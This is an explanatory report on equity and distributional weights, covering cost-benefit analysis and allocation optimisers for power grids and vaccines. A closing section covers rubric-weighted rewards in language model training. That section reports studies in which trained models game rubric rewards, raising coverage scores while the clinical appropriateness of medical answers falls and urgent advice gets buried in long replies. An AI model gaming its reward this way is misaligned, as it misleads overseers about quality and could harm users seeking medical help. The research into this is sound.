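Supporters of distributional weights point out that an analysis without them still gives everyone's pound a weight of 1. This matters because analysts often value a benefit by what people would pay for it. Suppose two households mind traffic noise equally, but one has four times the income of the other. If η is 1, the richer household would pay £200 for quiet and the poorer one £50, so an unweighted analysis counts the same nuisance four times as heavily for the richer household. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argues that weights correct this by making a dollar of impact represent the same amount of welfare at any income.

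Opponents object that this treats people unequally. With an η of 1.4, a $1,000 loss to a household with four times the median income counts as $144. In *Advice on Guidance*, a peer review of the draft circular, Blomquist wants the main estimates to use ordinary market values, with separate figures for the effects on each group. The two sides disagree about whether money or well-being should count equally, which no estimate of η can settle.

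The disagreement is smaller where agencies already use one value for everyone. American regulators value preventing any death at the same amount, about $12 million, although richer people would pay more to reduce their own risk. OMB told agencies not to add income weights to such figures, since a uniform value already favours people on low incomes.

A more practical objection is that cash may help poor households more cheaply. The flood barrier costs £10 million and saves its beneficiaries £4.5 million. Giving them £6 million instead would leave them better off and save taxpayers £4 million. This argument is strong when the payment is a real option, but weaker when no government is going to make it. Taxes also have costs because they can discourage work.

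The charge of false precision concerns how the numbers look to the people who use them. In a comment on the draft circular, published by the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023), Howard Beales objected to an approach that "cloaks policy judgments in seemingly technical modeling choices" and predicted repeated revisions as politics changed. The circular's withdrawal in 2025 bore this out. Dudley, who once ran the OMB office responsible for regulation, also thought the draft steered results towards the administration's preferences. However, returning to unweighted totals restores a different judgement, that η is zero, and those totals look just as technical. Britain's rule of showing both weighted and unweighted totals deals with much of this objection, because readers can see exactly what the weights have changed.

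Income can also be a poor measure of disadvantage. Suppose two people each have £20,000 a year, but one spends £5,000 of it on costs caused by a disability. With an η of 1.3, the formula gives both the same weight. If it used income after those costs, the disabled person's weight would be 45 per cent higher.

Using one income figure for a whole group causes a similar problem. Suppose a third of a neighbourhood's households have half the national median income, a third have the median and a third have one and a half times the median. The Green Book's formula uses the group's median income, so the neighbourhood gets a weight of 1. If analysts weighted each household separately, the average weight would be 1.35. The choice of map unit therefore affects these weights as well as vulnerability indices.

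Analysts also have to work out who ends up with a benefit. If a new railway station raises rents, landlords may receive much of the benefit that analysts weighted as going to poor tenants. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) considers how benefits pass from one market into another.

A composite score can include disability directly, but its designers then have to decide how much disability counts relative to poverty. An agency that prefers the income formula could subtract the extra costs of disability from income before applying it, much as the Green Book already adjusts for household size. That works for expenses such as wheelchairs and heating bills, but it would be much harder to put a price on having no neighbour who can help in a flood.

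## Equity scores inside allocation algorithms

An equity weight affects people only through the plan it leads an agency to choose. For large problems, such as restoring a power grid or distributing vaccines, agencies can use an optimiser, a program that searches the possible plans for the one with the best value of the objective function. If that function includes a composite score, who gets help depends not only on how places rank but also on how far apart their scores are, the benefits of each project and any physical limits.

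### Four districts and two grants

Suppose an agency can fund a project in two of the four districts, and the optimiser picks the pair with the largest total of:

value = (1 + λ × score) × benefit

Here λ (lambda) sets how much the score matters. If λ is 0, only the benefits count. If λ is 1, a benefit in a district with the maximum score of 1 counts twice as much as the same benefit in a district with a score of 0. Unlike a plain product of score and benefit, this formula still counts benefits in districts that score 0.

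| District | Benefit | Score | Value, λ = 0 | Value, λ = 1 | Value, λ = 1, scores halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.333 | 100 | 133.3 | 116.7 |
| B | 90 | 0.533 | 90 | 138.0 | 114.0 |
| C | 80 | 0.583 | 80 | 126.7 | 103.3 |
| D | 110 | 0.361 | 110 | 149.7 | 129.9 |

Without the score, the agency funds D and A. With λ at 1, it funds D and B. C, the most vulnerable district, gets nothing in either case because its project does the least good.

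Halving every score leaves the vulnerability ranking unchanged but makes D and A the best pair again. A designer could cause this by rescaling the score to run from 0 to 0.5 instead of 0 to 1. The two versions would have a rank correlation of 1, so a check that compared only ranks would miss the change. Adding 0.5 to every score also makes D and A the best pair, because it brings the ratios between the districts' weights closer to 1.

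The ranking can also change while the allocation stays the same. With percentile ranks instead of min-max values, B overtakes C as the most vulnerable district, but the agency still funds D and B. A rank check would raise a false alarm here.

The objective's formula determines which changes to the scores affect the algorithm's choice. If the objective is simply score multiplied by benefit, halving every score halves the value of every plan, so the choice stays the same. Adding a constant to every score can change the choice because it changes the ratios between scores.

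### The cost of using the wrong weights

Raising the weight on poverty from one third to 0.6 changes the scores to 0.600 for A, 0.520 for B, 0.483 for C and 0.217 for D. With λ at 1, the best pair is then A and B, with a value of 296.8. An agency that kept funding D and B would get 270.6, a regret of 26.2, or 8.8 per cent of the attainable value.

| Pair funded | Regret if equal weights are right | Regret if poverty should have 0.6 |
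|---|---|---|
| D and B | 0 | 8.8% |
| A and B | 5.7% | 0 |
| D and A | 1.6% | 1.0% |

The pair D and A is not the best under either specification, so an optimiser that uses only one of them would not choose it, but it never falls more than 1.6 per cent short of the best pair. An agency that can't decide between the specifications could minimise the larger of the two regrets or average the two sets of scores. Both methods pick D and A here. The agency would also fund that pair with no score at all, so in this example the score helps only if the agency can decide how much poverty should count.

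### Why choices stay the same and then jump

As λ rises, the total value of each pair rises along a straight line:

- D and A: 210 + 73.1λ
- D and B: 200 + 87.7λ
- B and C: 170 + 94.7λ

The optimiser always picks the highest line, so its choice changes only where two lines cross. The first crossing is at λ = 0.68 and the second at λ = 4.32. Raising λ from 0.7 to 4.3 therefore has no effect on who gets a grant, while raising it from 0.68 to 0.69 moves a whole grant from A to B. Changing the weights inside the score works the same way, because each pair's value also changes linearly as weight shifts from one indicator to another.

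Where two lines cross, the two pairs have equal value. Just past the crossing, an agency that keeps the old pair has almost no regret, but A's residents gain or lose an entire project depending on which pair it funds. The choice of specification can therefore matter to the people affected even when regret is low.

The jumps occur because each project is all or nothing. If the agency could divide its money freely and each district's benefit grew with the square root of its funding, the best share for each district would be proportional to the square of its value in the first table. Halving the scores would then move no district's share by more than two percentage points. This stability also depends on diminishing returns. If every pound in a district did as much good as the one before, the optimiser would still fully fund the best projects first and leave the others with nothing.

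### Scores as multipliers in published models

American utilities sometimes cut the power in dangerous weather because power lines can start wildfires. *Managing Wildfire Risk and Promoting Equity through Optimal Configuration of Networked Microgrids* (Taylor, Setyawan and colleagues, 2023) models a grid that can split into microgrids, sections that run on their own solar panels and batteries. The optimiser selects which blocks of the grid to keep on while total fire risk stays below a limit. It multiplies the electricity demand of each block it switches off by a vulnerability score, and minimises the total.

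They tried this objective on a small test grid with random scores, along with two others, one that used only demand and one that used only the score. For each objective, they ran the optimiser at about 1,000 risk limits and ranked the blocks by how often each one stayed on.

| Block | Demand (kW) | Score | Priority, demand only | Priority, score only | Priority, demand × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
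| 2 | 185 | 9 | 4th | 1st | 2nd |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 5th | 4th | 5th |
| 4 | 1,013 | 4 | 1st | 3rd | 1st |
| 5 | 25 | 6 | 3rd | 2nd | 3rd |
| 6 | 200 | 3 | 2nd | 5th | 4th |

Taylor and colleagues conclude that multiplying the equity score by demand gives a sensible compromise. Block 2, the most vulnerable, rises from fourth to second. But demand varies far more than the scores do, so it has more influence on the result. Block 2's score would have to be about 5.5 times block 4's for its product to be larger. Block 5 ranks above block 6 although its product is only a quarter as large, probably because keeping block 5 on adds less fire risk.

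The roughly 1,000 limits produced only 15 different plans. Sometimes tightening the limit switched a block back on, presumably because a different combination of blocks then fitted under it.

A second test applied the CDC index to a realistic model of part of the San Francisco Bay Area. The optimiser halved the fire risk and still served 99.6 per cent of demand. With so little unmet demand, the choice of weights could hardly affect the total, so the test is more informative about the value of microgrids than about the score.

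Taylor and colleagues also make a questionable construction choice. They add up the CDC scores of all the loads in a block, then multiply the sum by the block's total demand. Suppose one block has ten homes and another has twenty, all identical. The larger block has twice the demand and twice the summed score, so its product is four times as large. Each of its homes therefore counts twice as much as a home in the smaller block. Averaging the scores in each block instead of summing them would avoid this.

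A similar problem appears in a model of vaccine distribution. Jozani, Sageer and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-echelon Demand-driven Supply Chain Model for Proactive Optimal Control of Epidemics*, calculate a priority weight for each county or other local area as follows:

1. They convert its CDC index, initial infection rate and population to z-scores.
2. They square the three z-scores, add them and take the square root.
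3. They divide the result by the total for the state, so that the weights within each state add up to 1.
4. They multiply by a factor that is larger in states with worse access to healthcare.

Squaring removes the minus signs. A county with z-scores of 2 for vulnerability, 1 for infections and 0 for population gets √5, or 2.24, in the second step. So does a county with −2, −1 and 0, although it is much less vulnerable and has fewer infections. A county that is average on all three gets zero. As written, the formula gives higher scores to counties that are further from average in either direction. Adding the z-scores without squaring them would keep the direction, but the designer would then have to handle negative weights.

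The third step has the side effect of giving more weight to the average county in states with fewer counties. Texas has 254 counties and Delaware has three, so the average county weight before the healthcare adjustment is 1/254 in Texas and 1/3 in Delaware. In this part of the objective, a dose in an average Delaware county would count about 85 times as much as one in an average Texas county. Other parts of the model reduce this imbalance by minimising infections and rewarding a minimum number of doses per resident everywhere.

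Jozani and colleagues estimate that their approach could prevent more than 2 million infections and 30,000 deaths in six months. The estimate covers the whole system, which also plans deliveries and vaccination centres, so it isn't evidence that the priority weights are right. They compare the weighted version with one that minimises inequality in doses per resident. The comparison is a useful test of two equity rules, but it replaces the whole rule instead of varying the three components of the weight.

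*Hazard-Responsive Digital Twin for Climate-Driven Urban Resilience and Equity* (Shen and Zhou, 2025) also applies weights to data sources. It describes a digital twin, a computer model of a city district that updates itself from sensors, drones and satellites during a disaster. A learning algorithm gives each source a weight and raises that weight when the source proves accurate or consistent. In a simulated wildfire, power cut and heatwave, the system mapped vulnerable clusters such as clinics and low-income housing. Opening cooling centres early and sharing power between buildings cut the population-weighted heat risk by 11 to 13 per cent.

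A system can improve the weight it gives a data source with experience, because it can compare that source's temperature readings with other readings. No sensor measures how much a clinic should count relative to a block of flats, so the system's ability to learn the first kind of weight is no reason to think that an algorithm could learn the second kind in the same way.

### A 40 per cent rule on a model of the Texas grid

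A government can also use vulnerability as a constraint. In 2021, President Biden set the Justice40 goal of directing 40 per cent of the benefits of federal climate and energy investments to disadvantaged communities. The Climate and Economic Justice Screening Tool identified those communities by census tract, using thresholds instead of adding up indicators. In general, a tract qualified if it was above the 65th percentile nationally for low income and above the 90th for at least one burden, such as climate risk. Land belonging to federally recognised tribes also qualified.

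President Trump revoked the order behind Justice40 on 20 January 2025, and the screening tool went offline within days. The design is still worth studying because other programmes, including one in California, reserve fixed shares of money for listed places.

Pollack, Piansky and colleagues (2025), in *Equitably Allocating Wildfire Resilience Investments for Power Grids*, tested such a rule on a synthetic grid that resembles the one serving most of Texas. Burying a power line removes its fire risk, so the utility can keep it on in dangerous weather. At $7 million a mile, a $1 billion budget covers about 143 miles. The optimiser chooses which lines to bury to minimise the share of electricity demand that goes unmet over five days in June 2021.

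They defined vulnerable tracts in two ways, using either the federal screening tool or a ranking in the top quarter of Texas tracts on at least one of the CDC index's four themes. They also interpreted the 40 per cent rule in two ways, as a share of spending and as a share of the reduction in unmet demand. The table shows unmet demand for all residents and for Indigenous residents, who fared worst without any investment.

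| Plan | All residents | Indigenous residents |
|---|---|---|
| No lines buried | 1.22% | 2.52% |
| $1 billion, no equity rule | 0.33% | 0.97% |
| 40% of spending, federal tool | 0.35% | 1.07% |
| 40% of reduction, federal tool | 0.45% | 1.41% |
| 40% of spending, CDC index | 0.37% | 1.18% |
| 40% of reduction, CDC index | 0.37% | 0.88% |

Unmet demand among all residents could only rise or stay the same, because a constraint can only remove plans from the optimiser's choice. More seriously, three of the four rules also left Indigenous residents with more unmet demand than they had without a rule. The fourth reduced it from 0.97 to 0.88 per cent, a reduction Pollack and colleagues call minimal. Every rule raised low-income residents' unmet demand, from 0.33 per cent to between 0.34 and 0.40 per cent.

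### Why the rule failed

Part of the problem is that the rule sets a share instead of an amount. Suppose one plan restores 100 units of power, 35 of them to vulnerable places, and another restores 80 units, 32 to vulnerable places. Only the second plan satisfies a 40 per cent rule, yet it gives less power to both vulnerable places and other places. Something like this may have happened in Texas with the federal tool, since the rule on reductions left both low-income residents and residents overall worse off. A rule that required a minimum amount of power to be restored to vulnerable places would not reject the first plan in favour of the second.

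The spending version has a different weakness because it counts dollars spent rather than power restored. An expensive line to a thinly populated area helps meet the quota even if few people benefit. Pollack and colleagues found that spending per Indigenous resident rose under the rule, but outages among Indigenous residents did not fall.

The tools also missed many of the places that lost power. The CDC index classed about 38 per cent of all Texas tracts as vulnerable, but only 28 per cent of those that lost power. In the model, low-income residents lost less power than average before any investment, probably because many live in cities where fire risk is low. An index that gives poverty a heavy weight will therefore direct money away from many of the outages.

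Pollack and colleagues mainly blame what they call the "curse of aggregation". Indigenous people make up less than 1 per cent of the Texas population and less than 5 per cent even in the tracts where their share is highest. Their poverty rate is nearly double the state's, but a tract average mostly reflects their neighbours.

This explanation is convincing, but probably not the only one. Pollack and colleagues also tried a version of the federal tool that considered only income and wildfire risk and compared tracts within Texas. It still missed 26 tracts with above-average poverty, a relatively high Indigenous share and a high risk of ignition. The tool's data measure how far a fire is likely to spread, while the study's shutoffs depend on how likely a line is to start one. Some tracts may have failed to qualify because the tool measured the wrong fire risk. Better data could fix that without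 smaller map units.

### Protecting groups directly

As an alternative, Pollack and colleagues used a min-max objective, in which the optimiser minimised the highest percentage of unmet demand in any of five racial and ethnic groups. This objective needs no vulnerability index, and a group's size doesn't affect how much it counts.

| Plan with $1 billion | All residents | Indigenous residents |
|---|---|---|
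| Minimise total unmet demand | 0.33% | 0.97% |
| Min-max | 0.49% | 0.75% |
| Min-max, plus 40% of reduction, CDC index | 0.45% | 0.75% |
| Min-max, plus 40% of reduction, federal tool | 0.41% | 0.79% |

The min-max plan cut Indigenous residents' unmet demand by 23 per cent compared with the plan that ignored equity, but it raised unmet demand across all residents by almost half. It also showed that, within the optimiser's tolerance, no plan with this budget could bring the worst-affected group's unmet demand below about 0.75 per cent.

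Some of that extra unmet demand was avoidable. Adding the CDC rule gave the same result for Indigenous residents and lowered overall unmet demand from 0.49 to 0.45 per cent. The plain min-max objective scores these two plans equally because it includes only the worst-off group's outcome. Pollack and colleagues did minimise total unmet demand in a second step, but only after fixing which lines to bury. Letting the second step choose among all the line selections that protect the worst-off group equally well would give a fairer estimate of how much that protection adds to total unmet demand.

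The combination with the federal tool gave slightly less protection but resulted in lower total unmet demand. Pollack and colleagues acknowledge that policymakers must decide whether reducing one small group's unmet demand from 0.97 to 0.79 per cent justifies raising the overall rate from 0.33 to 0.41 per cent. They also note that the law may not allow public agencies to use race directly in this way.

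The results come from five days on a synthetic grid, and Texas utilities have not historically used such shutoffs. The model assumes that everyone connected at the same point on the grid loses the same share of power, so it can't identify which households lose power. Protecting Indigenous residents therefore means protecting the places where they live, and most of the people who benefit are their neighbours. Where a tract is within reach of several connection points, the formula that connects tracts to the grid assigns more of the population to the more distant ones, which looks like a mistake in either the paper or the model. Correcting it could change the exact percentages.

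### When repairs set the limit

On the Texas grid, the main decision was which lines to bury before a dangerous period. Mao and colleagues instead study repairs after a disaster, when some places have no power until crews fix the lines. Their test grid has 33 connection points and six broken lines, which ten crew members have 24 hours to repair.

The cheapest plan leaves one area without power for 17 hours because the area has low demand and no generators, so repairing its line early saves little money. The area can have power for at most 7 of the 24 hours, or 29 per cent of the time, however the utility allocates power after the repair. The plan that most helps the worst-served area repairs that line sooner, which cuts the blackout to 10 hours and raises the limit to 58 per cent. It costs 52 per cent more in total, including the economic cost of unmet demand.

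A higher vulnerability score can't raise a place's allocation above such a limit. In the earlier toy case, the more vulnerable place had a score of 2 and got two thirds of what it needed. If a late repair means that it can receive at most 40 per cent, the best plan gives it 40 per cent and the other place 60 per cent. That plan is still the best if the more vulnerable place's score rises from 2 to 5.

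The score matters more among locations that already have a connection. During an evening shortage on the test grid, a location with a score of 5 kept full power while two locations with a score of 1 took more of the cuts. The utility could distribute the cuts this way without changing the repair schedule.

Mao and colleagues also limited how far the total cost could exceed that of the cheapest plan. The table shows the worst result at any location. A location's result is its score multiplied by the hours of service it lost, so lower numbers are better. Partial cuts count as fractions of an hour. The last column adds their minimum-service rule, set at 75 per cent of the service that a plan ignoring vulnerability would provide.

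| Maximum extra cost | Worst result, no minimum service | Worst result, with minimum service |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 65 | 70 |
| 40% | 60 | 70 |
| 50% | 45 | 70 |
| No limit | 30 | 30 |

With the service rule, raising the limit on extra cost from 25 to 50 per cent does not improve the result, but removing the limit improves it greatly. Without the rule, the first 15 percentage points of extra cost improve the result by 5, and the next 10 improve it by a further 15.

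Mao and colleagues prove that this acceleration can't happen while the yes-or-no decisions, including where crews work and when batteries charge, stay the same. With those decisions fixed, each additional dollar buys at most as much improvement as the one before. A larger gain after a smaller one means that the optimiser has switched to a different set of decisions, as the agency in the four-district example switches from one pair to another.

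Physical constraints can also make stricter fairness less costly. Under α-fairness, setting α to 2 raised costs by 88 per cent, while the extreme case, in which only the worst-served location counts, raised them by 52 per cent. Under the fairness formula, losing half the power is equally bad at a small location and a large one, but the cost depends on how much electricity is lost. When Mao and colleagues gave every location the same demand, the loss of service no longer fell as α rose.

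The experiments vary α, the minimum service and the cost limit, but the main results use a single set of vulnerability scores, random whole numbers from 1 to 5. The experiments therefore show how a score can affect repairs, but don't measure how much its construction matters. The range of the scores alone could make a large difference. On a scale from 1 to 5, an hour without power in the most vulnerable place counts as much as five hours in the least vulnerable. If a utility used CDC percentile ranks instead, an hour in a tract with a score of 0.98 would count as much as 49 hours in a tract with a score of 0.02.

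## Weighted rewards in language model training

The algorithms in the previous section choose from a fixed set of plans. Training a language model on a score is riskier because nobody can list in advance every answer that might raise the score. For tasks such as medical advice, where a program can't simply check whether an answer is right, developers can use a rubric reward.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

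Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small model on about 20,000 medical prompts and another on about 20,000 science prompts. The procedure works as follows:

1. For each prompt, a language model writes a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, using a reference answer as a guide. It labels each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall.
2. The model in training writes 16 answers to the prompt.
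3. A second language model, the judge, gives each answer a verdict of 1 or 0 on each criterion.
4. A program multiplies the verdicts by their weights, adds them up and divides by the sum of the weights.
5. The training algorithm makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand at 1.0 for Essential criteria, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. They phrase pitfalls positively, so an answer earns the 0.9 by avoiding the mistake. The table applies these weights to two answers to an invented question about sudden chest pain.

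| Criterion | Label | Weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance | Essential | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains the signs of a heart attack | Important | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Suggests noting when the pain began | Optional | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Mentions a later check-up | Optional | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Avoids suggesting exercise to test the pain | Pitfall | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
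| Reward | | | 1.9 / 3.2 = 0.594 | 2.2 / 3.2 = 0.688 |

The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares the answers to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If these were the only two answers, their advantages would be −1 and +1. Training would make the model more likely to give Answer 2, which never mentions an ambulance.

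The weights in a rubric usually reflect priorities about quality or safety rather than equity, so a rubric reward resembles a vulnerability index only in structure.

That shared structure still causes some of the same problems. For example, dividing by the sum of the weights makes a criterion's share depend on how many other criteria the rubric contains. A single Essential criterion has 36 per cent of the total weight in a rubric with six Optional criteria, but 15 per cent in one with 19.

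Training on rubrics still worked better than training on the judge's overall rating without a rubric. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians, the best rubric-trained model scored up to 31 per cent higher. For that model, the judge read the whole rubric, including the labels, and gave one rating from 1 to 10, which replaced the weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights easier to interpret but harder to tune.

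Scores also depended on where the rubrics came from. In a smaller test on HealthBench, models trained with this overall rating scored 35.9 per cent with rubrics drawn from reference answers, 34.8 per cent with rubrics written by people, and 32.0 per cent with rubrics made without reference answers.

### Equal weights, unequal contributions

Criteria with equal weights can contribute unequally to a reward, much as indicators can have unequal influence on an index. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied judges that give continuous scores instead of 1 or 0. The score is the logarithm of the judge's probability of answering "yes" minus the logarithm of its probability of answering "no", so confident verdicts lie far from zero. For criterion k:

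score = a_k + Δ_k × Y + ε

Y is 1 if the answer truly meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The judge's average score is a_k for answers that fail, and the gain Δ_k is how much higher the average is for answers that pass. The residual ε is this answer's score minus the judge's average for answers with the same Y.

Suppose answer i meets more of the K criteria than answer j. With equal weights, the difference between their rewards splits exactly into three parts:

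R_i − R_j = B + G + E

- **B** is the average gain, times the number of extra criteria that i meets, divided by K. It is the difference that would remain if all gains were equal and the judge made no errors.
- **G** comes from unequal gains. For each criterion that only i meets, add its gain minus the average gain. For each that only j meets, subtract the same quantity. Then divide by K.
- **E** is the sum of i's residuals minus the sum of j's, divided by K.

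Suppose three criteria have gains of 10, 10 and 40, which average 20. Answer i meets the first two and answer j meets only the third. Without residuals, B is 20 / 3 = 6.7 and G is (−10 − 10 − 20) / 3 = −13.3. Their sum, the reward for i minus the reward for j, is −6.7, so j gets the higher reward even though it meets fewer criteria.

When Fan and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of rescaling the scores so that every criterion had the same gain, accuracy fell in five of six comparisons with Mistral-7B as the judge. In one of these, the share of answer groups that the reward ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30 to 70.26 per cent. The rescaling used the true labels, which a developer would not normally have.

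Rescaling removes G but can make E larger. After rescaling, a judging error of 5 points equals half a criterion where the gain is 10 and an eighth of a criterion where the gain is 40. Rescaling also loses the accuracy that G adds when it favours the better answer. The original scores ranked 99.00 per cent of pairs correctly when G was positive and 86.44 per cent when it was negative.

Fan and colleagues had more success limiting extreme scores. For each prompt, they sorted the scores into a low and a high cluster, found the median of each, and moved any score outside those two medians to the nearer one. Exact-ranking accuracy rose to 77.22 per cent. When they trained Mistral-7B on writing tasks, its score on a writing benchmark rose from 43.3 to 45.8 with the original rewards and to 52.2 with the limited ones. Replacing the Mistral-7B judge with a better one, Qwen3.6-27B, improved ranking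 more, raising accuracy from 75.30 to 84.89 per cent without any change to the scores.

Using the importance weights supplied with one dataset, instead of equal weights, lowered exact-ranking accuracy in four of ten settings and raised it in four. But the correct ranking in this test depends only on how many criteria each answer meets, so a weighted reward loses accuracy if it puts an answer that meets one vital criterion above an answer that meets two trivial ones. The result is therefore poor evidence against importance weights.

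### Changing the weights

In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) tested the effect of emphasising one dimension of a reward. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B to turn written descriptions into diagrams of business processes. A program scored each diagram from 0 to 1 on syntax (16 rules about how its elements connect), readability (15 measures of complexity) and fidelity (seven measures of similarity to a reference diagram). The reward was a weighted average of the three scores. In most versions, an invalid diagram received −1.

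The study covers 48 configurations, which combine the two models, two starting points, six rewards and two ways of generating output. The choice of how to generate output is made only after training, so the 48 configurations appear to come from 24 trained models. The table shows the results for Llama when training began from a version already fine-tuned on example diagrams.

| Weights | Syntax | Readability | Fidelity | Valid diagrams out of 105 |
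|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
| 60% on syntax | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 82 |
| 60% on readability | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.593 | 82 |
| 60% on fidelity | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.564 | 38 |

Every dimension scored lower when it had 60 per cent of the weight than when it had a third. With Qwen, however, emphasising syntax made no significant difference to the syntax score, emphasising readability raised readability from 0.923 to 0.946, and emphasising fidelity lowered fidelity from 0.567 to 0.548.

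One possible reason is that the training algorithm, like GRPO, compares answers to the same prompt. If the answers hardly differ in syntax, a reward based mostly on syntax gives the algorithm little to learn from. Dividing by the standard deviation then turns small, accidental differences into large advantages.

Chance may also explain part of the collapse. Rombach and colleagues ran two versions of the equal-weight reward that are mathematically identical but use separate code. When training began from Llama without fine-tuning, one version scored 0.839 on syntax and the other 0.664, a gap of 0.175 with no change in the reward weights. The drop when syntax was emphasised was 0.264. This comparison is rough because the scores cover only valid diagrams, and the two versions produced 39 and 88. The significance tests compare diagrams from particular trained models, so they can't show whether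 a second training run with 60 per cent on syntax would also collapse.

In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) found much smaller effects. They trained agents, which are language models that use tools such as web search, on a reward with four dimensions: safe choice of tools, safe inputs to those tools, safe responses and helpfulness. One version of the reward used fixed weights, while the other let a language model set the weights for each task. Across three models, safety scores differed by 0.1 to 3.0 points between the two versions, and scores for correct tool use differed by at most 1 point.

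Removing a whole dimension changed the scores more. Removing response safety lowered the safety score by 12.0 points. Removing the dimension for tool inputs raised the safety score by 6.2 points but lowered the score for using tools correctly by 3.8 points.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Focal Reward* that equal weights and weights chosen by GPT-4o gave average benchmark scores less than a point apart on each of three models. These results are compatible with the collapse in the diagram study because they came from milder changes in weights. Loye and colleagues compared two sensible ways to weight the same dimensions, whereas Rombach and colleagues gave one dimension three times the weight of each of the others. The evidence suggests that moderate changes in weights often matter little, but a developer can't assume that giving a dimension extra weight will improve it.

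### When easy criteria pay for a missed one

In the chest-pain example, Answer 2 makes up for its most serious omission by meeting three less important criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how far training can push a model toward such answers. Its researchers trained the small model Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, then measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each case. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on and the training didn't use, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. In the table below, from the same paper, every row after the first describes a trained model.

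| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One overall rating by the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |

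With the weighted sum as the reward, coverage rose by 5.5 points and appropriateness fell by more than half. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model gave a reply of about 10,900 characters that failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Shortening the answers or changing the weights barely helped. Two other language models compared pairs of medical answers without seeing a rubric. One chose the untrained model's answer in 66 per cent of cases and the other in 94 per cent.

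The researchers could see the incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9. Paraphrasing an answer without changing its meaning changed the reward by about one point, so the penalty for deleting the advice was no larger than noise.

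A weighted sum adds a fixed amount to the reward for each criterion the model meets, however hard that criterion is. When criteria are grouped, the model receives the group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Suppose a group has three criteria, which the model meets independently of one another. If it meets each of the first two 90 per cent of the time, meeting the third adds an expected 81 per cent of the group's weight. If it meets each of them only 10 per cent of the time, meeting the third adds an expected 1 per cent. The model therefore gains little from meeting the easy criteria in a group if it usually fails the others.

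The rewritten groups also contain conditions that cancel the credit, such as delaying urgent care. The model trained on this version scored 10.8 points higher on appropriateness than the one trained on the weighted sum, but still well below the untrained model. One reason is that the reward still adds the groups together, so the model can earn credit for extra material in one group while failing another. Its answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training.

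The overall rating did as well as the rewritten groups without any rule that criteria must hold together. The results therefore support moving away from scoring each criterion separately and adding the scores more than they support any particular alternative. The harm also depends on the task, since training on a weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16.0 points in writing.

### Gating essential criteria

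Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use a stricter rule for questions about images. Their rubrics label each criterion as essential or additional, and the reward is:

reward = content gate × format gate × sum of (weight × score)

Each gate is either 0 or 1. The content gate is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more score at least 0.5 but less than 1. The format gate is 0 for faults such as endless repetition. With this rule, Answer 2 in the chest-pain example would get a reward of 0 and Answer 1 would keep its 0.594.

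Across three training datasets, models trained with the method scored on average 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than models trained only on whether the final answer was correct. The method also uses programs to check some criteria exactly and rescales the scores, so those gains can't be attributed to the gate.

Huang and colleagues tested simpler rules of this kind and found that they did worse than weighted sums. The table shows averages over six benchmarks.

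| Model | Veto if a hard rule fails | Emphasis on the lowest criterion score | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.2 | 40.6 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 61.4 | 61.3 | 65.5 |

A gate can leave the model with nothing to learn from. If all the answers to a prompt fail an essential criterion, they all get a reward of 0, and the rewards don't show which was closest to passing. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar problem, in which merging all the criteria into one group gave every answer in a set the same reward about two thirds of the time. Gates are therefore likely to work best for requirements that the model already meets some of the time.

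The benchmarks may also understate the value of a gate, because the standard score for one of the six, HealthBench, is the coverage measure that rose while appropriateness fell. Huang and colleagues' comparison is good evidence that gates can reduce general performance, but it doesn't directly test whether they prevent a model from burying the most important advice.

Huang and colleagues propose adjusting the weights during training instead:

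new weight ∝ original weight × (1 − P)²

P runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the answers meet a criterion, counting high-reward answers most. The full formula adds a small constant to 1 − P and keeps the total weight the same. It multiplies the weight of a criterion with a P of 0.4 by a factor 36 times as large as the one for a criterion with a P of 0.9. When the weights started equal, adjusting them this way raised the average benchmark score by 2.0 to 2.4 points compared with keeping them fixed.

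Like equity weights, the multipliers give more weight where the shortfall is larger, but the shortfall is in meeting a criterion rather than in anyone's circumstances. Because the multipliers change from one set of answers to the next, the original weights also poorly describe what the training rewards.

### Training with one set of weights and judging by another

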